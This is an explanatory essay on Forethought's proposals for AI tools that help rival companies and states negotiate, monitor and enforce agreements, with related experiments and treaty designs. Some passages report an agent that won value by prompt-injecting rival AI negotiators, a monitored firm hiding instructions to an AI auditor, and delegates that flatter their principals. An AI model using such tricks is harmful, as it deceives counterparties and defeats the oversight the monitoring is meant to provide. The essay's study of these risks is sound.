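# Forethought's proposals for AI tools that help rival actors coordinate and commit

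## Why Forethought wants coordination tools built early

Forethought is a nonprofit research organisation that studies how people should respond to explosive progress in artificial intelligence. Its researchers want people to start building coordination tools, which are AI applications that help parties find, agree on, monitor or enforce mutually beneficial arrangements. They worry most about rivals, chiefly competing AI companies and states, which may want the same outcome but fail to reach it because they can't trust each other.

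Forethought's proposals appear mainly in three texts. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, describe the problem, which is that very fast AI progress would force the world to make many hard-to-reverse decisions at once. Three days later, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, argued for speeding up AI applications that reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, published under Forethought's name, describes individual tools and belongs to a set of design sketches introduced in Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026). The term "defense-favoured" is a caution, because the same tools could help companies collude or a small group plan a coup. Forethought therefore backs carefully chosen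 designs and is uneasy about speeding up all coordination technology.

### A century in a decade

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI does much of AI research itself, so that AI and then technology in general advance far faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it would probably fit a hundred years of technological progress into ten. They base this on their estimate that, as of early 2025, the hardware available for running AI systems was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a system at a fixed level of ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together, these rates increase the effective number of AI workers 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4 per cent. This difference matters little while AI contributes little to research, but once AI systems together do as much research as people do, AI's growth rate largely determines how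 fast total research effort grows.

Forethought's model, which comes from growth economics, implies that fitting a century of progress into a decade would take a 600-fold rise in research effort, close to a doubling every year. The model allows for ideas getting harder to find and for researchers duplicating each other's work. Forethought raises the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce laboratory equipment. Even its conservative scenario, in which effort grows fivefold each year, ends up near ten million-fold, about 1,000 times the higher requirement. This growth depends on AI first catching up with human researchers, which Forethought thought likely within two decades and possible within one.

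Forethought's evidence that AI was catching up with human experts is now out of date. In March 2025, AI systems could solve over 70 per cent of a set of real software problems and match experts on machine-learning tasks of up to about four hours. Better evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's progress on well-specified tasks is roughly twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance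 and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

A doubling in the pace of capability progress may also understate how much the researchers' work has sped up. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, reasons backwards from the doubling to estimate that speed-up. Capability depends on computing power as well as algorithms, so for capability to advance twice as fast, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Better algorithms in turn depend on experiments as well as labour, and in a simple economic model that means squaring the figure, which gives a speed-up in labour of four to nine times. She then guesses about tenfold, since the easy discoveries are made first. Her figure rests on a rough initial estimate and several rough assumptions, although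 Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about twelvefold.

People outside the laboratories get no such boost. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the last century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Diplomats and legislators would have similarly little time to bargain over weapons and powers that did not exist the year before.

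### What stops rivals from making a deal

MacAskill and Moorhouse give four reasons why many bargains that would leave everyone better off never happen. The parties may never discover the deal, or working out the terms may cost more than the deal is worth. A party may withhold private information, perhaps because revealing it would weaken its bargaining position. Or a party may be unable to credibly promise to keep its side, even though it would gladly bind itself if it could.

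Forethought gives the example of biological weapons. All the major countries would probably prefer that nobody develop them, and they can see this without help. But a state that gives up its own programme has no reliable way to check that the others have done the same, and little power to make them. Forethought's proposed tools roughly match these obstacles: AI brokers to find deals, AI negotiators to make bargaining easier, monitoring that protects secrets, and devices that make promises hard to break.

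The central case is a race between AI developers. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe the problem as coordinating to go slowly enough that developers can be justifiably confident their systems are safe. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that competition works against this, because developers who take shortcuts on safety get ahead and more careful rivals then lower their own standards to keep up. Forethought says better coordination may be close to necessary for getting through the arrival of more powerful AI safely, provided that caution really is what serves everyone best. If each developer would slow down as long as the others did, a trustworthy way of checking might be enough. A developer that would rather win whatever the others do is a harder problem, because the agreement would have to be enforced.

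Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that on 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the whole industry to slow the pace at which it makes models more capable, so that safety measures could catch up. METR was then partway through measuring Anthropic's own pace. Outsiders have little evidence to tell whether Anthropic was being hypocritical by calling for a slowdown while accelerating, or whether it sincerely wanted a general slowdown but expected to lose ground by slowing alone.

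Outsiders have little evidence partly because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, on the ground that it could accelerate other AI developers. That may well be true, but it means Anthropic has most reason to withhold the facts a rival would want to see before agreeing to slow down. METR saw the confidential evidence and published its conclusions, which is a human version of the confidential monitoring that Forethought would like AI auditors to do.

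### Why not leave it to superintelligence

An obvious objection is that early work on coordination would be wasted whatever goals the first superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) has. If its goals are hostile to ours, treaties between companies won't matter. If it shares our goals, we can ask it to solve the coordination problems, and it will do so better than anybody working today.

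MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems can wait for better AI. For example, they see limited value in searching for drug candidates by hand shortly before an AI can do it. But they argue that other challenges will arrive before more capable AI is available. People could use AI of only middling ability to seize a country or a company. If they succeed, they will also control the more powerful systems that come later, so those systems may not be available to help anyone else. The race between developers is an even clearer case, because an agreement on how carefully to approach superintelligence is useless once someone has built it.

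Some opportunities to coordinate are also temporary. Governments are settling norms on autonomous weapons now, and those norms could shape how many drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and the last significant one has stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years. Some agreements to share power appeal to both sides only while neither knows who will win.

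Forethought's remaining argument is that new treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence would not necessarily speed that up much. But if AI can't speed up treaty-making, negotiation tools seem to have little purpose, and if it can, waiting for better AI seems reasonable. The argument is consistent with building negotiation tools early only if AI speeds up some parts of treaty-making and not others. AI could plausibly search for terms and draft them quickly, but people would still need time to learn to trust an AI mediator with state secrets, or to change procurement rules so that officials may use one at all. The argument from delay is therefore a much stronger reason to start early on trust and permission than to write negotiating software years ahead of need.

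### What a few months could buy

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect companies to build most valuable applications soon after the technology allows, and they find it hard to imagine anyone moving an important one forward by decades. Where the commercial value is obvious, extra effort may gain a few weeks or months. For tools with weaker incentives, or ones that are harder to picture, it might gain many months or even years.

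Forethought claims that building these tools even a few months earlier could make a difference. When AI improves quickly, a tool that keeps up with the frontier can do much more than one that is six months behind. The order in which capabilities arrive matters too. In the bioweapons case, AI able to help design a new pathogen might arrive in spring, and AI inspectors that can check a laboratory without leaking its secrets might arrive in autumn. Developing the inspectors eight months sooner would make them available before the AI that can help design pathogens. Forethought adds that there must also be time to build a working system around the new capability, which here means an inspection regime that states have joined.

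Speeding up a technology is also more practical than slowing one down, because a willing group can start on its own. Slowing down a dangerous technology usually takes a consensus. *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (Forethought, 2025) gives the reason: "If anyone makes the breakthrough, the breakthrough is made." The appendices also consider whether the plan would backfire by speeding up AI in general. Forethought expects negotiation tools to have a very small effect of this kind, since they lie at the edge of core AI research. Success might add to the hype and attract money, but the work would also draw talented people away from other parts of AI.

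Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt name four levers, and a tool for negotiating between AI companies can illustrate all of them.

One is data and evaluation. AI systems learn quickly when a computer can score the result, which is how AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, could improve by playing against itself. Negotiations have no such score, so Forethought suggests building benchmarks to grade the tools. Much of the difficulty seems to be deciding what counts as a good deal, and for whom.

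Scaffolding is the software that surrounds a model and organises its work. For coordination, it might have the model draft many possible agreements and estimate what each coalition would think of them. The next generation of models may make such software pointless. Forethought would still build it if it helped during a critical period, or if using it produced data that helped later systems.

Forethought also expects that as AI takes over research, changing a company's research priorities will become about as easy as shifting its spending on computing power. Leaders who already cared about treaty verification could assign a large automated workforce to it as soon as the work became feasible, so persuading leaders of its importance beforehand could be very valuable.

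The last lever is removing whatever keeps people from using a finished product, such as clumsy interfaces, poor reputation, weak privacy, and institutions that aren't ready. For example, even an excellent AI mediator can't help two companies if their lawyers won't let it read the files.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt therefore argued in 2025 that perhaps 30 per cent of the people working on existential risk should already be making such applications a focus, and that in time more than half might reasonably work on related projects. The figure covers everything they favour, including forecasting tools and automated safety research, so coordination would get only part of it. They justify a big shift on the grounds that the area is under-explored, that it offers a chance to direct huge amounts of AI labour, and that people can work on it in parallel, whereas policy specialists compete for a few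 opportunities to influence policy. They give no calculation for choosing 30 per cent rather than 10 or 50, so the number is best read as an expression of how strongly they feel.

Forethought concedes in the appendices that market forces may swamp early investment, that a charitable project may displace one a company would have funded, and that automation may later make the same work trivially easy to repeat. Speeding up a tool is still worthwhile if it arrives at a crucial moment or if the speed-up lasts. This case is stronger for some coordination tools than for others. Forethought sees clear commercial incentives for faster and cheaper negotiation, arbitration and networking, so a bargaining assistant for businesses would be a poor use of scarce altruistic effort. Confidential monitoring is a better candidate, because it may need large investments up front and its benefits spread too widely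 for any one customer to pay for them. But it is also among the hardest tools to build, so early funding could easily go to prototypes that fail.

METR's findings both strengthen and weaken the case for building early. If AI research has doubled its pace, a month's head start matters more than it did when Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt wrote, but anything tied to a particular model becomes outdated sooner. That favours work that stays useful across model generations. The appendices mention high-quality datasets, and the slow work of persuading a foreign ministry to accept an AI auditor is probably another example.

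## Tools for negotiating an agreement and checking that it is kept

Forethought lists six technologies, roughly from the most to the least achievable with present AI. Fast facilitation would help a group find out where its members agree. Automated negotiation would search for deals, and automated arbitration would settle disputes cheaply. Background networking would introduce people who have something to offer each other. Structured transparency would let the public check an institution's claims against its internal records, and confidential monitoring would let one party check on another without seeing its secrets. Two more technologies support these six. AI delegates would act for one person, company or state, and "charter tech" would predict how a constitution or a set of rules will work in practice. Automated negotiation, confidential monitoring and automated arbitration matter most between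 rivals.

### From a briefing to a proposal

Suppose two AI companies are discussing a joint limit on how fast they scale up training. In Forethought's design, each company briefs its own AI delegate, which reads the background documents and asks about anything unclear, such as whether the company would accept a tighter limit in return for a longer one. The delegates then talk to a neutral mediator, a separate AI system run by a trusted third party. The mediator receives private information from each side without sharing it with the other, and looks for deals that both would like. A delegate checks with its company when it is unsure what the company would want on an important point. The leaders of each company then receive a proposal and an explanation of why it would be hard to get more.

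Forethought admits that the security needed for high-stakes talks doesn't exist yet, and that nobody knows how to make sure a delegate serves its principal's real interests instead of telling the principal what it wants to hear. Forethought suggests practising on small matters first, such as the temperature of an office.

MacAskill and Moorhouse proposed a simpler version of the idea in 2025. Their AI delegates would share the secrets each side is afraid to reveal, output the agreed deal and forget everything else. Human negotiators can't deliberately forget what they have heard.

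*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) models how deleting what was disclosed in a failed negotiation could help an inventor sell an idea to an investor. The investor won't pay for an idea without seeing it, but has no need to pay after seeing it. So the inventor reveals nothing and no deal happens. In the model, both sides instead send AI agents into a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer chip whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. If the agents agree, the hardware releases the idea to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If they don't, it deletes the whole session.

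The inventor can now reveal everything, and the two agents split the gain from the deal equally. If an invention is worth $10 million with the investor's help and $4 million without it, the gain is $6 million, so the inventor gets $7 million and the investor keeps $3 million.

Secure hardware sometimes gets hacked, so Stephenson and colleagues divide the secret among several hardware providers, a certain number of which would have to collude to steal it. The secret is safe as long as each colluder's expected share of its value is less than the expected penalty. If five providers must collude, each breach has a 20 per cent chance of detection, and each provider would pay a $10 million penalty, the scheme protects secrets worth up to about $103 million. The formula assumes that the providers are companies that fear fines. It gives states little assurance, because a government that wants a rival's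 military secrets can order its own chipmaker to cooperate and pay the fine itself.

Another question is whether AI agents would use the protection if they had it. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten language models play the seller of an invention and measured how much each revealed to a buyer, on a scale from 0 to 1, across 2,000 trials covering ten inventions and four situations. Average disclosure was 0.30 when the prompt described an ordinary environment and 0.45 when the models were merely told that the environment was secure. Adding what looked like cryptographic proof from the hardware, known as an attestation, raised it only to 0.47. When the attestation failed, disclosure fell to 0.09.

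The averages hide large differences between models. Seven of the ten revealed more after a successful attestation, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 going from 0.24 to 0.64, but three revealed less, and GPT-4o's score fell by 0.53. All ten revealed less after a failed attestation. So the models responded sensibly to evidence of danger but not consistently to evidence of safety, and many were willing to believe a claim without proof. The scores are a rough guide to what the models believed about their surroundings, because no secure hardware was involved and a model may withhold information for reasons other than distrust.

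Bottazzi and Park took up this question after disappointing results with *Diplomacy*, a board game in which players negotiate alliances before moving their armies. They expected AI players to form more alliances when failed talks left no trace. Instead, the players exchanged fewer messages and formed fewer, weaker alliances. The game resembles relations between states more than selling an invention does, though its players don't answer to voters or generals. The result suggests that a confidential channel won't help much until the delegates know how to use it.

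### Why lying to the mediator can still pay

Forgetting protects a party that tells the truth but doesn't give it a reason to do so. Forethought concedes that a party will sometimes benefit from misleading even a perfectly discreet mediator, citing impossibility theorems. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved the central one in 1983.

In a simple example, one seller and one buyer each know only their own value for an item, and each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A naive mediator asks both for their values, approves a sale whenever the buyer's is higher, and sets the price halfway between. If the seller is honest, a buyer whose true value is 0.9 can expect to gain about 0.20 by also being honest. If the buyer says 0.6 instead, they lose the sale whenever the seller's value is between 0.6 and 0.9, but they pay less when a sale goes through, and their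 expected gain rises to 0.27. The seller has a similar reason to overstate their value. When both misreport, some sales that would have benefited both don't happen.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no cleverer mediator can fully solve this. If each side's value is private and neither can be sure in advance that a deal is worth making, no set of rules can achieve all of the following at once:

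- every beneficial deal happens
- each side does best by being honest
- nobody expects to lose by taking part
- no outsider has to put in money

In the example, the buyer values the item more than the seller does in half of all cases, and the average gain from trade in those cases is 1/3. If every such sale went ahead, the average gain across all cases would be 1/6. Under the best feasible rule, a sale goes ahead only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. That happens in 9/32 of cases, with an average gain of 1/2, which yields 9/64 across all cases, or about 84 per cent of the ideal. A mediator can make honest reporting the best strategy for both sides under this rule by setting the price at a third of the sum of the two reported values, plus 1/6.

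The rule loses 16 per cent of the potential gains because the sales it blocks, about 44 per cent of those that would have benefited both sides, are the ones with the least to gain. The mediator must also commit to refusing these sales. If the buyer says the item is worth 0.6 and the seller says 0.4, the mediator must refuse the sale even though both would profit. Unlike two shoppers who may never meet again, two governments can reopen talks the next day, and if they expect to, they have less reason to be honest the first time.

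In an online exchange about the sketches, a reader raised a version of this problem, asking why a mechanism shouldn't make full honesty the best strategy and accept the loss, since the theorems limit what any mechanism can achieve. One author replied that the theorems assume perfectly rational players. Real players might not be able to work out when lying helps, so a mediator could be designed to make that calculation very hard, though he said this might not work. Another author suggested relying on reputation, repeated dealings, and including more parties and issues, but said he had no theorem to cite. The reader thought a larger game might reduce the total loss, much as credit scores and gossip do, but noted that the theorems apply to the larger game too. An author also mentioned claims that the losses are small in practice. The reader skimmed a paper on this and was unconvinced because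 it allowed each side only a few possible values.

Reputation seems more promising than relying on players who can't calculate, because the players are AI delegates, whose makers will train them to calculate better every year. But reputation works only if somebody finds out later who lied, which is harder if the mediator has deleted the evidence.

The theorem also matters less when both sides already know that some deal is worth having. If the lowest value the buyer could place on the item is above the highest value the seller could, a fixed price between the two always works and nobody gains by lying. An agreement not to build biological weapons may meet this condition for the major powers, but a limit on AI training probably doesn't, because a government that secretly believes it is about to win the AI race may prefer no limit.

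### What happened when AI agents bargained

For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues held a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and negotiated with every other agent over buying a chair, renting a flat and the terms of a job, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. Agents with friendly instructions reached agreement more often, so they earned more overall in the flat and job negotiations. But when they reached a deal, they got less from it than dominant agents did.

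The agent that captured the most value for itself was instructed to combine a bargaining technique with a form of cheating called prompt injection, which means slipping commands into a message so that the AI reading it obeys them. The other agents revealed what they were prepared to offer, and this agent pushed for exactly that. It ranked in the bottom 4 per cent for how satisfied its counterparts were, which ruined its overall score. The overall winner planned its approach before each negotiation, had safeguards against revealing its plans, and reached a deal 81 per cent of the time.

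This is very different from diplomacy. The agents met once, had little to lose by walking away, and didn't have to carry out what they agreed. Newer models may also be harder to trick than GPT-4o-mini. But states have far stronger reasons to attack each other's AI delegates than contestants have to win a prize, and a delegate that reveals its government's fallback position would do more damage than a mediocre human ambassador.

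In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bargained over real goods for 69 of the company's employees. Claude first interviewed each employee for under ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then negotiated over Slack, the company's messaging system, without checking back with the employees, who each had $100 to spend. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one for a snowboard identical to the one the buyer already owned. The employees then met and exchanged the goods.

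The company also ran three parallel markets, and in two of them it randomly gave some people a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. An Opus agent sold one broken folding bike for $65, and a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38. Yet people rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

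The participants were colleagues trading unwanted household items in a friendly market, for tiny amounts. Still, if people can't tell when they got the worse deal, a government with the weaker AI has good reason not to let it negotiate with a rival's better one. A neutral mediator might reduce the stronger AI's advantage by looking for terms that suit both sides. Neither experiment included a mediator, so they left largely untested the part of Forethought's design that is meant to make negotiation fair.

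### An audit that reports only its conclusions

Forethought sketches a form of confidential monitoring that would let two rivals check whether the other is keeping a deal. Suppose company A has promised company B that it won't train any model above an agreed size this year. The two companies would jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it will answer, such as whether A has exceeded the limit.

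The auditor then gets access to all of A's data. It lists the possible explanations of what A has been doing and assesses how strongly each piece of evidence supports them. It can also ask for records that seem to be missing, such as the electricity bills for a data centre that staff emails mention but that doesn't appear in A's inventory.

At the end, the auditor writes a report in which it answers the agreed questions and describes how good its access was and whether anyone seemed to be trying to mislead it. The second part matters because finding no violation means little if the auditor saw only half the files. Both companies receive the same report, and the auditor's servers delete A's data.

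The most useful versions of such an audit would need to be extremely reliable, so Forethought suggests starting with easier work. Examples include checking that a company in a lawsuit has withheld only documents it may legally withhold, and confirming that a supply chain is ethical without naming the suppliers.

Faked data is probably the hardest problem. A controls its own records, and AI makes it easy to write thousands of consistent false ones. Asked about this, one of the sketches' authors said the auditor would have to explore actively, perhaps with camera-carrying robots sent to A's offices, because a world that stands up to exploration is much harder to fake than a folder of documents. The questioner fairly objected that many promises depend on interpretation rather than on anything a camera can see. A robot can count the chips in a building, but it will struggle to tell whether a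 research project is improving safety or making models more powerful. A could also hide instructions to the auditor in its files, the trick that worked in the negotiation competition.

A also worries that the auditor could keep a copy of the data or smuggle information out in the wording of its report. Even an honest report can leak information if B can ask enough narrow questions. For example, B could ask whether the largest training run was above a certain size, then repeat the question with different sizes. After a dozen such answers, B would know roughly what A is doing, so the two sides need to bargain over the questions as carefully as over the agreement itself.

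Both companies also need to be sure that the hardware is running the program they agreed on. If A hosts the machine, B will suspect tampering, and if B hosts it, A will suspect spying. Forethought proposes research into how to prove exactly what code is running on a computer when both parties are in the room with it. Until such a proof can hold up against a determined government, trusting a promise to delete the data will mean relying on the reputation of whoever owns the machine.

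### A treaty that counts chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that requires much less trust in software. The draft is by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations (slightly less than some leading open models of 2025 used) and monitor runs above 10²².

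Verification starts with the chips, because advanced training needs thousands of expensive, specialised ones. Within 120 days, every country would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities declared to the coalition. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the training threshold of 10²² operations and two years to reach the threshold of 10²⁴, so somebody with a small hidden cluster could make little progress towards a banned model.

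Any training run between the two thresholds would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. They would see the training code and data but couldn't remove any storage devices. To find hidden chips, governments would use sales records, satellites, power consumption, whistleblowers and their own spies. The treaty also bans research that would make AI more capable. Because ideas can't be physically detected, the coalition would check compliance with this ban by interviewing researchers. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

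Each superpower would therefore rely mainly on its own people inspecting physical objects, and neither would have to trust a shared AI system. But foreign inspectors would see a lot, and MIRI's researchers acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. They think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about 1,000 and expect that clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find. Better algorithms would also make small clusters more dangerous, because on past trends the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year.

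They considered monitoring chips remotely through security features built into the hardware, and estimated that versions robust enough for rival states were two to five years away. Even then, inspectors would first have to know where the chips were. This usefully corrects Forethought's sketch, because an auditor that reads all of a company's data still can't read the records of a data centre it doesn't know about. The two approaches could work together, with human inspectors establishing which machines exist and an AI auditor examining what ran on them, so that fewer foreign officials would need to see the code.

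### Settling a dispute

Monitoring may show what a party did without settling whether it broke the agreement, for example if it stopped one training run just below the limit and used the result to start another. Forethought proposes letting the parties add a contract clause that sends such questions to a neutral AI adjudicator.

The adjudicator would read the contract before any dispute arose, set out what it took the terms to mean, and ask both sides to confirm. It could also point out vague wording at this stage, which might prevent the argument over A's two training runs. If a dispute did arise, it would collect documents, logs and messages, interview each side and invite further evidence. It would then consider the case from different standpoints, including legal precedent, ordinary morality and each party's view, and simulate a debate where these conflict. Finally, it would give detailed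 reasons for its decision.

Payment could follow automatically if the parties placed money with a third party in advance. The adjudicator could add a small penalty for anyone who very probably submitted fraudulent evidence. A party that disagreed could pay a small fee to submit more evidence for a deeper automated review, or a larger fee to involve human auditors. It could ultimately go to court.

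Current models can do basic versions of most of this. Forethought doubts that their judgement is good enough for high stakes, and says the models can't handle conflicting digital evidence about physical events. One sensible way to test their judgement is to give an AI adjudicator the same documents as a human arbitrator and compare its decisions with the arbitrator's, which remain binding.

Neutrality is harder to test. Another reader of the sketches pointed out that if every tool runs on the same family of models, they will share blind spots and favouritism. An adjudicator built on an American model might treat a Chinese company fairly, but Beijing would have no easy way to confirm it. One remedy would be to have models from both countries judge the case separately and send any disagreement to people. Two companies could then let the decision release money they had already set aside, but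 states in a dispute over AI training would usually have set nothing aside, so the loser could ignore the ruling.

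## Ways to make an agreement binding between rival powers

A court can seize the assets of a company that ignores its ruling, but no court can do that to the United States or China. An agreement between them therefore lasts only while each has reason to keep it. Forethought's researchers hope AI could strengthen those reasons. It might provide commitment devices, which make breaking a promise impossible or harmful for whoever made it. It might also provide a third-party enforcer, which is a body or AI system separate from the parties with the power to make them comply.

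The most ambitious agreement that Forethought's researchers would like to make binding is a promise to share power after an intelligence explosion. Fin Moorhouse argues for it in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). In the paper, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as skilled people.

### Sharing before anyone knows who will win

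Moorhouse imagines that the US and China each control 10 units of resources today, and that one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others. Each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. The winner will get 10,000 units and the loser 1. They could instead agree now to take 5,000 each.

The gamble yields about 5,000 units on average, the same as an even split, so a power that cared only about the average would have no reason to sign. Moorhouse assumes instead that each power cares about the order of magnitude of what it controls, so that going from 10 units to 100 matters as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The value of an outcome is then its base-10 logarithm, which is 4 for 10,000 units and 0 for 1 unit. An even chance of either is worth 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. Each power should therefore prefer any guaranteed share above 100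 units to the gamble, including the 5,000 it would get from an even split.

A power whose chance of winning is p values the gamble at 4p, the same as a guaranteed 10⁴ᵖ units. An even split is worth the logarithm of 5,000, about 3.7, so the power accepts it if 4p is no more than 3.7, which means its chance of winning is at most about 92 per cent. Its rival applies the same test, so an even split suits both only when each one's chance of winning is between about 8 and 92 per cent. Outside that range they can still make a deal, but the likely winner demands a larger share as its chance of winning rises.

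| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader accepts | Least its rival accepts | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 2 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 879 |

Moorhouse argues that both powers should want to make a deal as early as possible, because the amount left to bargain over tends to shrink. Suppose the leader has a 70 per cent chance of winning, and next year's news is equally likely to move this to 50 or 90 per cent. The amount is 9,353 units today but averages 7,908 next year, because a move to 90 per cent would reduce it more than a move to 50 per cent would increase it.

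This overstates how much the powers lose by waiting if they would still make a deal next year, because a late deal also divides all 10,000 units. If they always split the gains from a deal equally, waiting gives the leader an even chance of 5,000 or about 6,990 units. Both would do better by agreeing today on 6,000 for the leader and 4,000 for its rival, which spares them the risk, but their combined benefit is only about 2 per cent of the total. The greater danger is that the leader becomes so confident that it stops negotiating.

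The result depends heavily on how much the powers dislike risk. If they disliked it less, so that value rose with the square root of resources, the even gamble would be worth about 2,550 units, and a power would reject an even split once its chance of winning passed 70 per cent. A leader who regards ruling only half the world as failure would always prefer to race.

Moorhouse also assumes that both sides agree on the odds of winning. A deal is still possible when they disagree widely, because an even split appeals even to two rivals who each put their own chances at 90 per cent. But if each is 95 per cent sure of winning, no split can satisfy both.

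The remaining assumption is that one side will take nearly everything. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the US could reassure its rivals, Patell and Guest (2026) say it is far from clear that AI could give any country such an advantage, partly because the country would have to be able to survive nuclear retaliation. But they add that governments may still act on the fear of it, and might even start a war to stop a rival from gaining it first. The risk of war strengthens the case for a deal, since Moorhouse's example leaves out the losses a war would cause.

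### When one side becomes sure of winning

A power that signed a deal when its odds of winning were even may later learn that it is almost certain to win. Keeping the deal then gives it 5,000 units, and breaking it gives it 10,000. Sanctions and a bad reputation won't deter a country that is about to dominate everyone who could punish it. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a short summary of the paper, objected that stronger parties have often broken their deals in the past.

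Patell and Guest study a one-sided version of the problem, in which the US tries to convince its rivals that it would never use such an advantage to destroy them as sovereign states. In their model, the rivals can't tell whether the US is restrained or aggressive. Making sacrifices in advance to show restraint doesn't help, because an aggressive US has more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding an attack and would willingly make the same sacrifices. A penalty that the US suffers only if it breaks its word can help, but it has to exceed whatever an aggressive US would gain from doing so.

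In Moorhouse's example, the penalty would have to exceed 5,000 units. Each power owns 10 units today, so pledging everything it has would cover less than a five-hundredth of the penalty.

However, the penalty needs to be that large only if betrayal is certain to succeed. For a power that values resources by order of magnitude, going from 5,000 units to 10,000 is a gain of 0.3 orders of magnitude, while falling from 5,000 to 1 is a loss of 3.7. It would therefore keep an even split as long as it saw at least an 8 per cent chance that betrayal would fail and leave it with 1 unit. Enforcement only has to stop each power from becoming nearly certain that it could get away with cheating.

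### Growing in step, and bargaining in stages

One of Moorhouse's remedies is for the two powers to grow in proportion, roughly keeping the balance they first agreed on. If one grows too fast or grabs extra resources, the other retaliates. If a small breach gains a country 10 units at once and retaliation then takes away 3 units a year, the country is worse off by the fourth year, so a reasonably patient government won't cheat.

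The threat of retaliation can enforce an agreement only if each side can see what the other has and no single breach is decisive, because a country that has already lost can't retaliate. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is a partial precedent. It limited defences against nuclear missiles so that both superpowers stayed vulnerable and neither could strike first without facing retaliation. Moorhouse suggests that rivals might similarly agree to let each side keep a way to disable the other's AI.

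His main worry is that a country might secretly amass the technology it needs to break away. The danger can grow quickly because a small lead in AI helps a country build better AI, so a breach that looks minor when it begins may be decisive by the time inspectors confirm it.

Special chips could make balanced growth easier to police. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explores hardware that would enforce agreed rules on how its owner uses it. Such chips might guarantee that AI leaves the balance of power among major states roughly where it was, or only that one state's AI won't undermine another's nuclear deterrent, even if the balance shifts. The narrower guarantee seems more acceptable to a country that expects to lead, because it can keep its lead. But Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology may need several years of development,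 and general scientific research by an AI could still produce new weapons that the chips' rules don't cover.

The powers could also bargain in stages. A first deal might cover only the resources they could use within about 20 years, with a commitment to negotiate again near the end of that period. Moorhouse points to the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know what Antarctica's resources would be worth to them.

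Whoever is stronger when a short deal expires can demand better terms, so the deal loses much of the insurance that made it attractive. As the expiry date approaches, both sides may race to improve their position, and the deal could collapse early. Twenty years is also a very long time if each decade brings a century of technological progress. A sensible deal would probably have to end after a year or two, or when AI passes some agreed level of ability, so the race for position would start much sooner.

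### Machines that punish their own side

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Dead Hand, a system to launch its nuclear missiles even if an attack had killed its leaders. Moorhouse thinks AI could make automatic retaliation far less crude, with a small response to a small breach. A government could also give an AI system the power to damage its own country if the government breaks the deal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a milder option, in which two nations verifiably restrict their automated militaries so that they can't be used to violate a treaty.

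The system makes an agreement binding only if the rival knows what it will really do, which is hard to verify. China could inspect an American system that supposedly shuts down American data centres after a breach and still be unable to rule out a hidden override.

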